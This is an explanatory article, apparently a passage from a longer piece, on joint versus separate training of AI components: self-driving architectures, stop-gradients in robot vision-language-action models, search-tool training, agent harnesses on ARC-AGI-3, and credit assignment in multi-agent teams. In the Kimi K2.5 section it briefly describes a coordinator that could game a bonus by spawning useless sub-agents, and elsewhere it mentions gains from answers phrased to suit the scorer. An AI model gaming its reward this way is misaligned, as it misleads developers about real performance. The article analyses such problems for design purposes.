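Waymo says its cars have more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. That is evidence that the whole service is safe, but it compares Waymo with people and not with a different architecture. A comparison with Tesla would not isolate the architecture either, as the services that both companies launched in Austin, Texas, in 2025 show:

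| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras only |
| Staff in the car at launch | None | A safety driver in the passenger seat |
| Source of driving data | Mainly its own driverless cars | Customers' cars, with a responsible driver |
| Trained system, by the company's account | Several modules trained together | One network |

Nebot and Berrio Perez, roboticists at the University of Sydney, supply most of these details. They favour end-to-end systems and judge that both services did well. But lidar could explain Waymo having fewer crashes, and the person ready to intervene could explain Tesla having fewer. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) describes the difference in training data, which could matter as much as either. Waymo also uses detailed maps, which some rivals consider unnecessary, and the two companies don't drive the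 same streets in the same conditions.

To isolate the effect of the architecture, someone would have to train different designs on the same data and test them in identical cars on the same routes. Nobody outside the companies can do that on real roads, but researchers can run similar tests in simulation. The most informative of these tests use designs from robotics.

### Why robot developers blocked the error signal

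A robot told to put a spoon in a bin has to understand the instruction, find the spoon and move its arm precisely. Many developers start with a vision-language model (VLM), trained on images and text. They attach a smaller network, the action expert, which reads the VLM's internal vectors at every layer and produces the movements. The VLM could write the movements as tokens instead, but this is slow. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model that does this took about 0.75 seconds to produce one second of movement.

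The action expert usually learns by a method called flow matching. During training, the developer mixes a recorded movement $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$a_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

The expert is trained to predict $a - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the real movement, from the mixture. If a joint's recorded position is 0.8 and the noise is 0.2, the mixture halfway between them is 0.5 and the correct direction is 0.6. Following that direction for the remaining half gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The robot generates a movement by starting from pure noise and taking a few such steps.

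The developer must then decide whether the expert's error should also adjust the VLM. The expert usually starts with random weights, so its first errors may change the VLM's weights for the worse. In the two-weight chain from the first section, where the target was 3, one training step raised the front weight from 1 to 1.2. If the back weight starts at −2 instead of 2, the output is −2 and the slope for the front weight is (−2 − 3) × (−2) = 10. With the same step size, the untrained back weight now causes the front weight to fall from 1 to 0, which erases what the front part had learned.

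Driess and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence prevented this with a method they call knowledge insulation, which puts a stop-gradient between the VLM and the action expert. The VLM still has to learn about movement, so it learns to predict movements as compressed tokens, while the expert learns to predict the same movements in continuous form. Each part therefore learns from its own error, although both have the same goal.

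Driess and colleagues say the barrier makes sense only if the VLM learns to predict actions directly. When they froze the VLM completely, the system scored 0%, because the VLM's existing knowledge of images and text didn't include enough about controlling a robot.

### What happened on real robots

In one test, a robot had to put household items in a drawer in a room not seen in training. The version with the stop-gradient did best. Without the stop-gradient, the robot had trouble following instructions, as the theory predicts. In another test, the task was to clear a table. The jointly trained version also did well when the training data came from one type of robot, but it completed less of the task when the data came from many types.

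Driess and colleagues also found that an older model, $\pi_0$, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. This comparison doesn't isolate the stop-gradient's effect, because $\pi_0$ also had no action tokens to learn from. Continuing to include ordinary images and text in training also protected the VLM, so the jointly trained version could follow instructions well without the stop-gradient.

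Other developers adopted the method. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes its use in Physical Intelligence's later model $\pi_{0.6}$. *LabVLA* (2026), which presents a model for laboratory robots, reports that letting the expert's error reach the VLM made the VLM's representations less reliable.

The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the opposite result on five tasks with real robots. Average progress on the tasks was 57.0% when the expert's error reached the VLM and 31.9% when a stop-gradient blocked it. Using the stop-gradient at first and then removing it gave 49.6%. Training on the expert's error alone, without action tokens, gave 36.6%, which was still better than the stop-gradient. With the stop-gradient, the expert's own loss fell more slowly and ended higher, which suggests that the VLM's output lacked some of the information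 the expert needed. In the invoice example, a first stage that never received the final error likewise sent the wrong signal.

Each of these teams tested its own model, and the models differed in data and training. The conflict could therefore have many causes.

### Separating the two signals

In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the two ways a VLM can learn about actions. They switched the action tokens on or off, and separately either let the action expert's error train the VLM or blocked it. Within each group of comparisons, they kept the architecture and data mixture the same. They continued ordinary training on images and text throughout to protect the VLM's existing knowledge.

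The results depended on the kind of driving test. In open-loop driving, blocking the error made little difference if the VLM had action tokens to learn from. Without the tokens, letting the error through reduced the distance between the planned and actual paths by about a quarter, so either the tokens or the error seemed to be enough.

In closed-loop tests, allowing the expert's error usually helped even when the VLM had action tokens. The driving figures below are the average amount of the route the car completed over 827 simulated scenes, with five attempts at each. The robot figures are average progress on three simulated kitchen tasks.

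| Test | With tokens: error blocked | With tokens: error allowed | No tokens: error blocked | No tokens: error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, both parts trained from the start | 60.0% | 70.3% | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| Driving, VLM trained first | 64.8% | 64.6% | 55.5% | 58.7% |
| Driving, action expert trained first | 59.7% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 60.4% |
| Robot, re-implementation of $\pi_{0.5}$ | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
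| Robot, MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

Allowing the error did better in nine of the ten pairs, and blocking it did better in the other by only 0.2 points. The first row counts against the argument about random weights. If an untrained expert's errors do serious damage, blocking them should help most when both parts start training together. But with action tokens, allowing the error helped driving most in that case, by 10.3 points, compared with 2.8 points when the expert had trained first. Continued training on images and text may have repaired any early damage.

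Adding the action tokens had mixed effects when the expert's error reached the VLM. It improved driving in all three schedules but lowered progress in both robot models, from 36.5% to 24.3% for MolmoAct2. A second training signal can evidently interfere with the first as well as support it, even when both describe the same movement.

Hancock and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so chance could explain the smaller differences. They also ran all their tests in simulation. Completing more of a route doesn't necessarily mean driving more safely. In the staged schedules with action tokens, the cars had higher rates of at-fault collisions when the expert's error reached the VLM, although they completed about as much of the route or more.

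The experiment also did not fully test the original reason for the barrier, which was to preserve the VLM's general knowledge. Hancock and colleagues asked the driving models to explain their plans and compared the explanations with reference answers. When the models used action tokens and both parts were trained from the start, 64.7% of the explanations passed on ordinary scenes with the error blocked, and 64.9% with it allowed. This is good evidence that joint training did not damage the models' ability to explain their driving. It is weaker evidence about whether a household robot would still understand an unusual request, which is where Driess and colleagues had found the barrier's benefit.

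Blocking the expert's error remains common in both fields. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes blocking as a way to protect the VLM while it learns from action tokens. But Hancock and colleagues list two driving systems, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, that block the error without these tokens, the combination that did worst in every row of the table.

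## Does tool use keep a model and its tools separate?

Tool use keeps a language model and its tools distinct, but it doesn't make them independent. Training normally changes only the model, which adapts to a fixed tool. Companies also design models and the software around them to suit each other, and the choice of software can greatly affect performance. When the tools are themselves AI models, a developer could train them all together, but in the clearest public example, the developer trained only the model that assigns tasks to the others.

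### One search, step by step

Jin, Zeng and colleagues trained language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to look things up in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. In Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, a search works as follows:

1. The model reads a question and reasons about it in writing. If it needs a fact, it writes a query between two special markers.
2. A separate program detects the closing marker, pauses the model and sends the query to a search engine.
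3. The search engine returns three passages, and the program pastes them into the model's text between another pair of markers.
4. The model continues from there. It can search again or give its final answer.

If the model writes neither a proper query nor an answer, the program adds a sentence telling it to rethink. The process ends when the model answers or reaches its limit on actions.

The model and the search engine exchange only text, and, as with written reasoning, the final error can't pass back through the choice of a token. A small change to the model's weights either leaves the query unchanged or changes at least one whole token, so the search results don't vary smoothly with the weights and backpropagation has no gradient to use.

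Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by trying out different queries and making the ones that lead to correct answers more likely. Suppose the model writes query A with probability $p$ and query B otherwise, and that these queries lead to a correct answer with probabilities $r_A$ and $r_B$. The expected score and its slope are

$$J = p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dp} = r_A - r_B.$$

If $r_A$ is 0.8, $r_B$ is 0.3 and $p$ is 0.4, the expected score is 0.50 and its slope with respect to $p$ is 0.5. Training therefore raises $p$, and at $p = 0.9$ the expected score is 0.75. The developer can estimate the slope from the scores alone, without knowing how the search engine works. Training adapts the model to the search engine, which itself stays the same.

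### How much does training add to prompting?

Jin and colleagues tested their models on seven sets of questions. The questions in three sets mostly need a single fact, and those in the other four need several facts combined. The table shows average results for a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

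| How the model answered | Single-fact questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 22.7% | 14.6% |
| Prompted to search while reasoning (two methods) | 24.2–33.4% | 14.5–17.9% |
| One automatic search before answering | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning, no search | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning, with search | 46.7% | 32.5% |

Training clearly beat prompting, but most of its advantage over a single automatic search was on multi-step questions, where the model has to use the first result to decide what to look up next. On single-fact questions, searching once for the question itself worked almost as well.

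The 41% improvement that Jin and colleagues report somewhat overstates the effect of training. It compares the base model after training, which had no earlier training in following instructions, with the instruction-following model before training. For the instruction-following model alone, training raises the overall score from 30.4% to 38.5%, an improvement of about 27%. Some of that improvement may not come from better searching. Reinforcement learning without any search also raised the overall score, from 18.1% to 27.1%, perhaps partly because the model learned to phrase its answers as the scoring required.

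Training on the whole sequence of searches and answers still required separating the model's text from the search engine's. Reinforcement learning makes the text of a successful attempt more likely, and that text includes passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Jin and colleagues excluded those passages from the loss because the model hadn't written them. When they included the passages, the base model's average score fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

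The base model also came to rely more on its tool, searching more often as training went on. *ReTool* (2025) describes a similar change in a model that learned to use a code interpreter, a program that runs code and returns the result. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote more code and called the interpreter earlier, and its responses were about 40% shorter. It apparently used the interpreter for work that it had previously done in text.

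A developer can also hold the model fixed and train the tool. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a 7-billion-parameter planner that learns to devise search strategies for a larger system whose answering model never changes. The planner's reward depends partly on whether the final answer is right. Training the tool suits a developer who rents a model from another company and can't change its weights.

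### Replaceable tools

Standard interfaces, such as the Model Context Protocol, make tools easier to replace. Connecting 5 models to 40 tools could require 200 connectors, one for each pair, but only 45 if each model and each tool supports a shared standard. With the standard in place, a company can change its search provider without rewriting the rest of its system.

But a standard covers the form of a request, while training also shapes its content. In the two-query example, suppose the company switches to a search engine for which query A works 30% of the time and query B 80%. The trained model, which writes A 90% of the time, would score 35%, while the untrained model would score 60%. The new search engine accepts every request, so no errors appear, but the trained model still favors the query that suited the old one. Jin and colleagues used the same search engine for all their methods,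 so their comparison doesn't show how much of the gain would remain after such a switch.

A developer can reduce this risk by training with several search engines, much as training on a mixture of tasks preserved more information in the two-signal example. The model would learn habits that work fairly well across search engines, but it would perform somewhat worse with any one of them than a model trained on that engine alone.

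### One model, two harnesses

Competition for the highest score, however, encourages developers to design a model and its surrounding software together. The software that runs a model as an agent, called a harness, shows the model what has happened, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model can remember.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context-management features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shorten long conversations by replacing older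 material with a summary (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different settings, but the gap is large at every setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in OpenAI's harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

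Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web later corrected its own comparison because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Some of the apparent progress between the two models came from the change of harness.

### Did joint training cause the gap?

OpenAI had already explained part of the harness effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

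OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries, so they may have adapted to this kind of memory and do worse with any other. A simpler explanation is that any player who forgets the plan after each move will struggle with a long game, whatever their training. Both explanations predict a higher score in OpenAI's harness, so the comparison doesn't favor either one.

A fairer test would train two models, each in a harness that manages memory differently, and then run both models in both harnesses. If one harness provides better memory, both models should do better in it. If the match between training and harness matters, each model should have an extra advantage in the harness it was trained in.

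Results from another company's model suggest that a large gain doesn't require joint training. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in an open-source harness from outside Anthropic. The same model scored 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The higher score is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it covers 25 games, the number in the public set, while the official results come from a semi-private set. The harness also lets the model write and run code, so memory isn't the only difference.

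The Strands harness follows a method from *PRO-LONG* (2026). It writes every observation, action and result to a log, which the model searches with code when it needs information. *PRO-LONG* uses this form of memory because coding agents can already search files. Its designers adapted the software to skills the models already had, with no training signal passing between the two. Software can therefore fit a model closely without joint training.

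A close fit can also make a harness less general. The Decoder describes an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained strategies for a particular game. Memory features like OpenAI's should transfer better between tasks, but they tie a customer to one supplier. Even ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so a customer presumably couldn't move it to a rival's model partway through a task.

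### When several agents beat one

A tool can itself be a language model with its own tools. In a typical system of this kind, a coordinating model divides a task among sub-agents and combines their results. Unlike a router between whole models, it can send parts of one question to different agents and query them again if an answer looks wrong. This resembles Drexler's services, although the agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions.

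Teams of agents do better than single agents on some tasks and much worse on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six kinds of task. Some teams pooled the answers of agents that worked alone, some had a coordinator, some debated as equals, and some combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents. The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier. The single agents and the teams had the same tools and the same limit on total steps.

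| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | About 32% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read the news about a merger while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, without waiting for each other. Crafting an item is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the item. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, but the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory, so only the crafting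 needed an agent. The messages between agents used up steps and tokens that they needed for the task.

Averaged over all tasks and teams, using several agents instead of one changed performance by −0.3%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the match between team and task matters more than the number of agents. They also suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room to improve. Six tasks aren't enough to separate these explanations. The crafting task was more sequential than financial analysis but also easier for a single agent. On the office tasks, a single agent already succeeded well over 45% of the time, yet the best team still did slightly better. The software and command-line results also come from only 20 problems per experiment.

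If the threshold is real, stronger models will leave fewer tasks on which a team improves accuracy. Teams also use more tokens than a single agent, and Kim and colleagues estimate that a team needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many for the same performance. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in web development tasks, agents used the fewest tokens each when there were about eight of them. But eight agents still use more tokens in total than one, and using fewer tokens per agent doesn't show that the finished website is better.

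Because agents exchange text, a team can include models that different companies trained separately. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a team whose coordinator creates sub-agents during the task and can choose a different model for each. In one *SwarmResearch* (2026) experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose which earlier solutions to develop further, and sub-agents running on MiniMax-M2.5, which had struggled as coordinator, developed them. A developer can therefore pick the best available model for each job, even if the models were not trained to work together.

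### Which agent deserves the credit?

Training the agents together should let them adapt to one another, but a shared reward gives each one a noisy signal. Suppose one agent searches for a document and another writes an answer from it. The searcher finds the right document 90% of the time, and the writer answers correctly from the right document 50% of the time. If the answer is correct only when both succeed, the team succeeds in 45% of its attempts.

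In 45 of every 55 failures (82%), the searcher did its job and the writer made the mistake. A reward based only on the final answer still gives the searcher a low score. These scoring errors average out over many attempts, because good searches lead to success half of the time and bad ones never do. But the developer needs many attempts to see this difference, and each attempt by a team of agents can be long and expensive.

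One remedy is to replace an agent with a weaker default and see how much worse the team does. The result depends on which other agents are present, so the Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose the team succeeds 80% of the time with both agents, 60% with only the searcher, 50% with only the writer and 40% with two defaults. The searcher's share of the credit is

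$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(60-40) + (80-50)\big] = 25 \text{ points},$$

and the writer's is 15. Together they account for the full improvement of 40 points.

The number of teams to test rises from four with two agents to 1,024 with ten and more than $10^{30}$ with a hundred, so developers of large teams can only estimate the values. Estimates for individual messages are rarer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collects 84 works on training teams of agents and related topics, and only one explicitly estimates how the outcome would have differed without a particular message.

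Joint training can also be unstable because each agent's best choice depends on what the others are doing. Suppose the searcher sends its findings as a table with probability $p$ and as prose otherwise, while the writer expects a table with probability $q$. If they succeed only when the formats match, the expected reward and the searcher's slope are

$$R = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial p} = 2q-1.$$

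When $q$ is 0.4, the slope is −0.2 and the searcher learns to send prose. If the writer meanwhile changes to $q = 0.6$, the slope becomes +0.2, so the searcher's last update went in the wrong direction.

Freezing the writer at $q = 0.4$ removes this problem but limits how well the team can do. The searcher's slope stays the same, and it soon learns to send prose every time. But the team succeeds only 60% of the time, because the writer still expects a table the other 40% of the time. If both agents learned and settled on the same format, they would succeed every time.

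### Training only the coordinator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes a coordinator that learns by reinforcement learning when to create sub-agents and what to ask of them. Moonshot chose to freeze the sub-agents, which are copies of the model from earlier in training. The coordinator treats their answers as outside information that training doesn't try to change, as Jin and colleagues' models treated search results. The report gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents, the difficulty of assigning credit and the instability of training.

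Freezing the sub-agents doesn't solve every problem with the reward. A coordinator that has never managed a team well may learn to do everything itself. Moonshot therefore paid it a small bonus for creating sub-agents. But a coordinator could collect that bonus by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot added another bonus for subtasks that the sub-agents completed:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

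The last term scores the final result. Moonshot gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end only this term counted.

Moonshot also limited the time a team could take instead of the total work it did. It counted the coordinator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each stage:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big).$$

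If the coordinator takes one step and three sub-agents take 4, 6 and 10, the stage counts as 11 steps. Dividing the same work into 6, 7 and 7 reduces the count to 8. A fourth sub-agent lowers the count only if it takes work from the slowest one, so the limit rewards a sensible division of the task.

On searches that required collecting many items, the team raised F1 from a single agent's 72.8% to 79.0% and finished up to 4.5 times as fast. F1 combines the share of correct items that were found with the share of found items that were correct. A trained coordinator can therefore get more out of a team than one agent achieves alone, at least on tasks that divide well. But the team was compared only with a single agent, so these results don't show that freezing the sub-agents was better than training them too.

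The team is also less modular than its division of labour suggests. The coordinator and its sub-agents come from the same model, so they share most of their knowledge, and removing one sub-agent doesn't remove a particular skill. They differ in their instructions, the text each one can see and, during training, whether each one learns. Moonshot first trained the coordinator with small sub-agents and later moved to larger ones. The coordinator could evidently keep learning after this change, though it may have needed the further training to adapt.

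Others besides Moonshot use this approach. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* describes AgentFlow, which divides an agent into a planner, a tool user, a checker and an answer writer, most of them frozen copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Other researchers train several agents at once. Zhang's collection classifies many of their methods but doesn't rank them against training the coordinator alone. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly taught a coordinator when to stop.

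Moonshot's later model, Kimi K2.6, can run up to 300 sub-agents, and the company has previewed teams that include other companies' models. Such a team would be much harder to train jointly, since Moonshot can't adjust the other companies' weights. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, and sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler together. According to Zhang, neither company has disclosed in its public documents whether it trains its models for this kind of teamwork.
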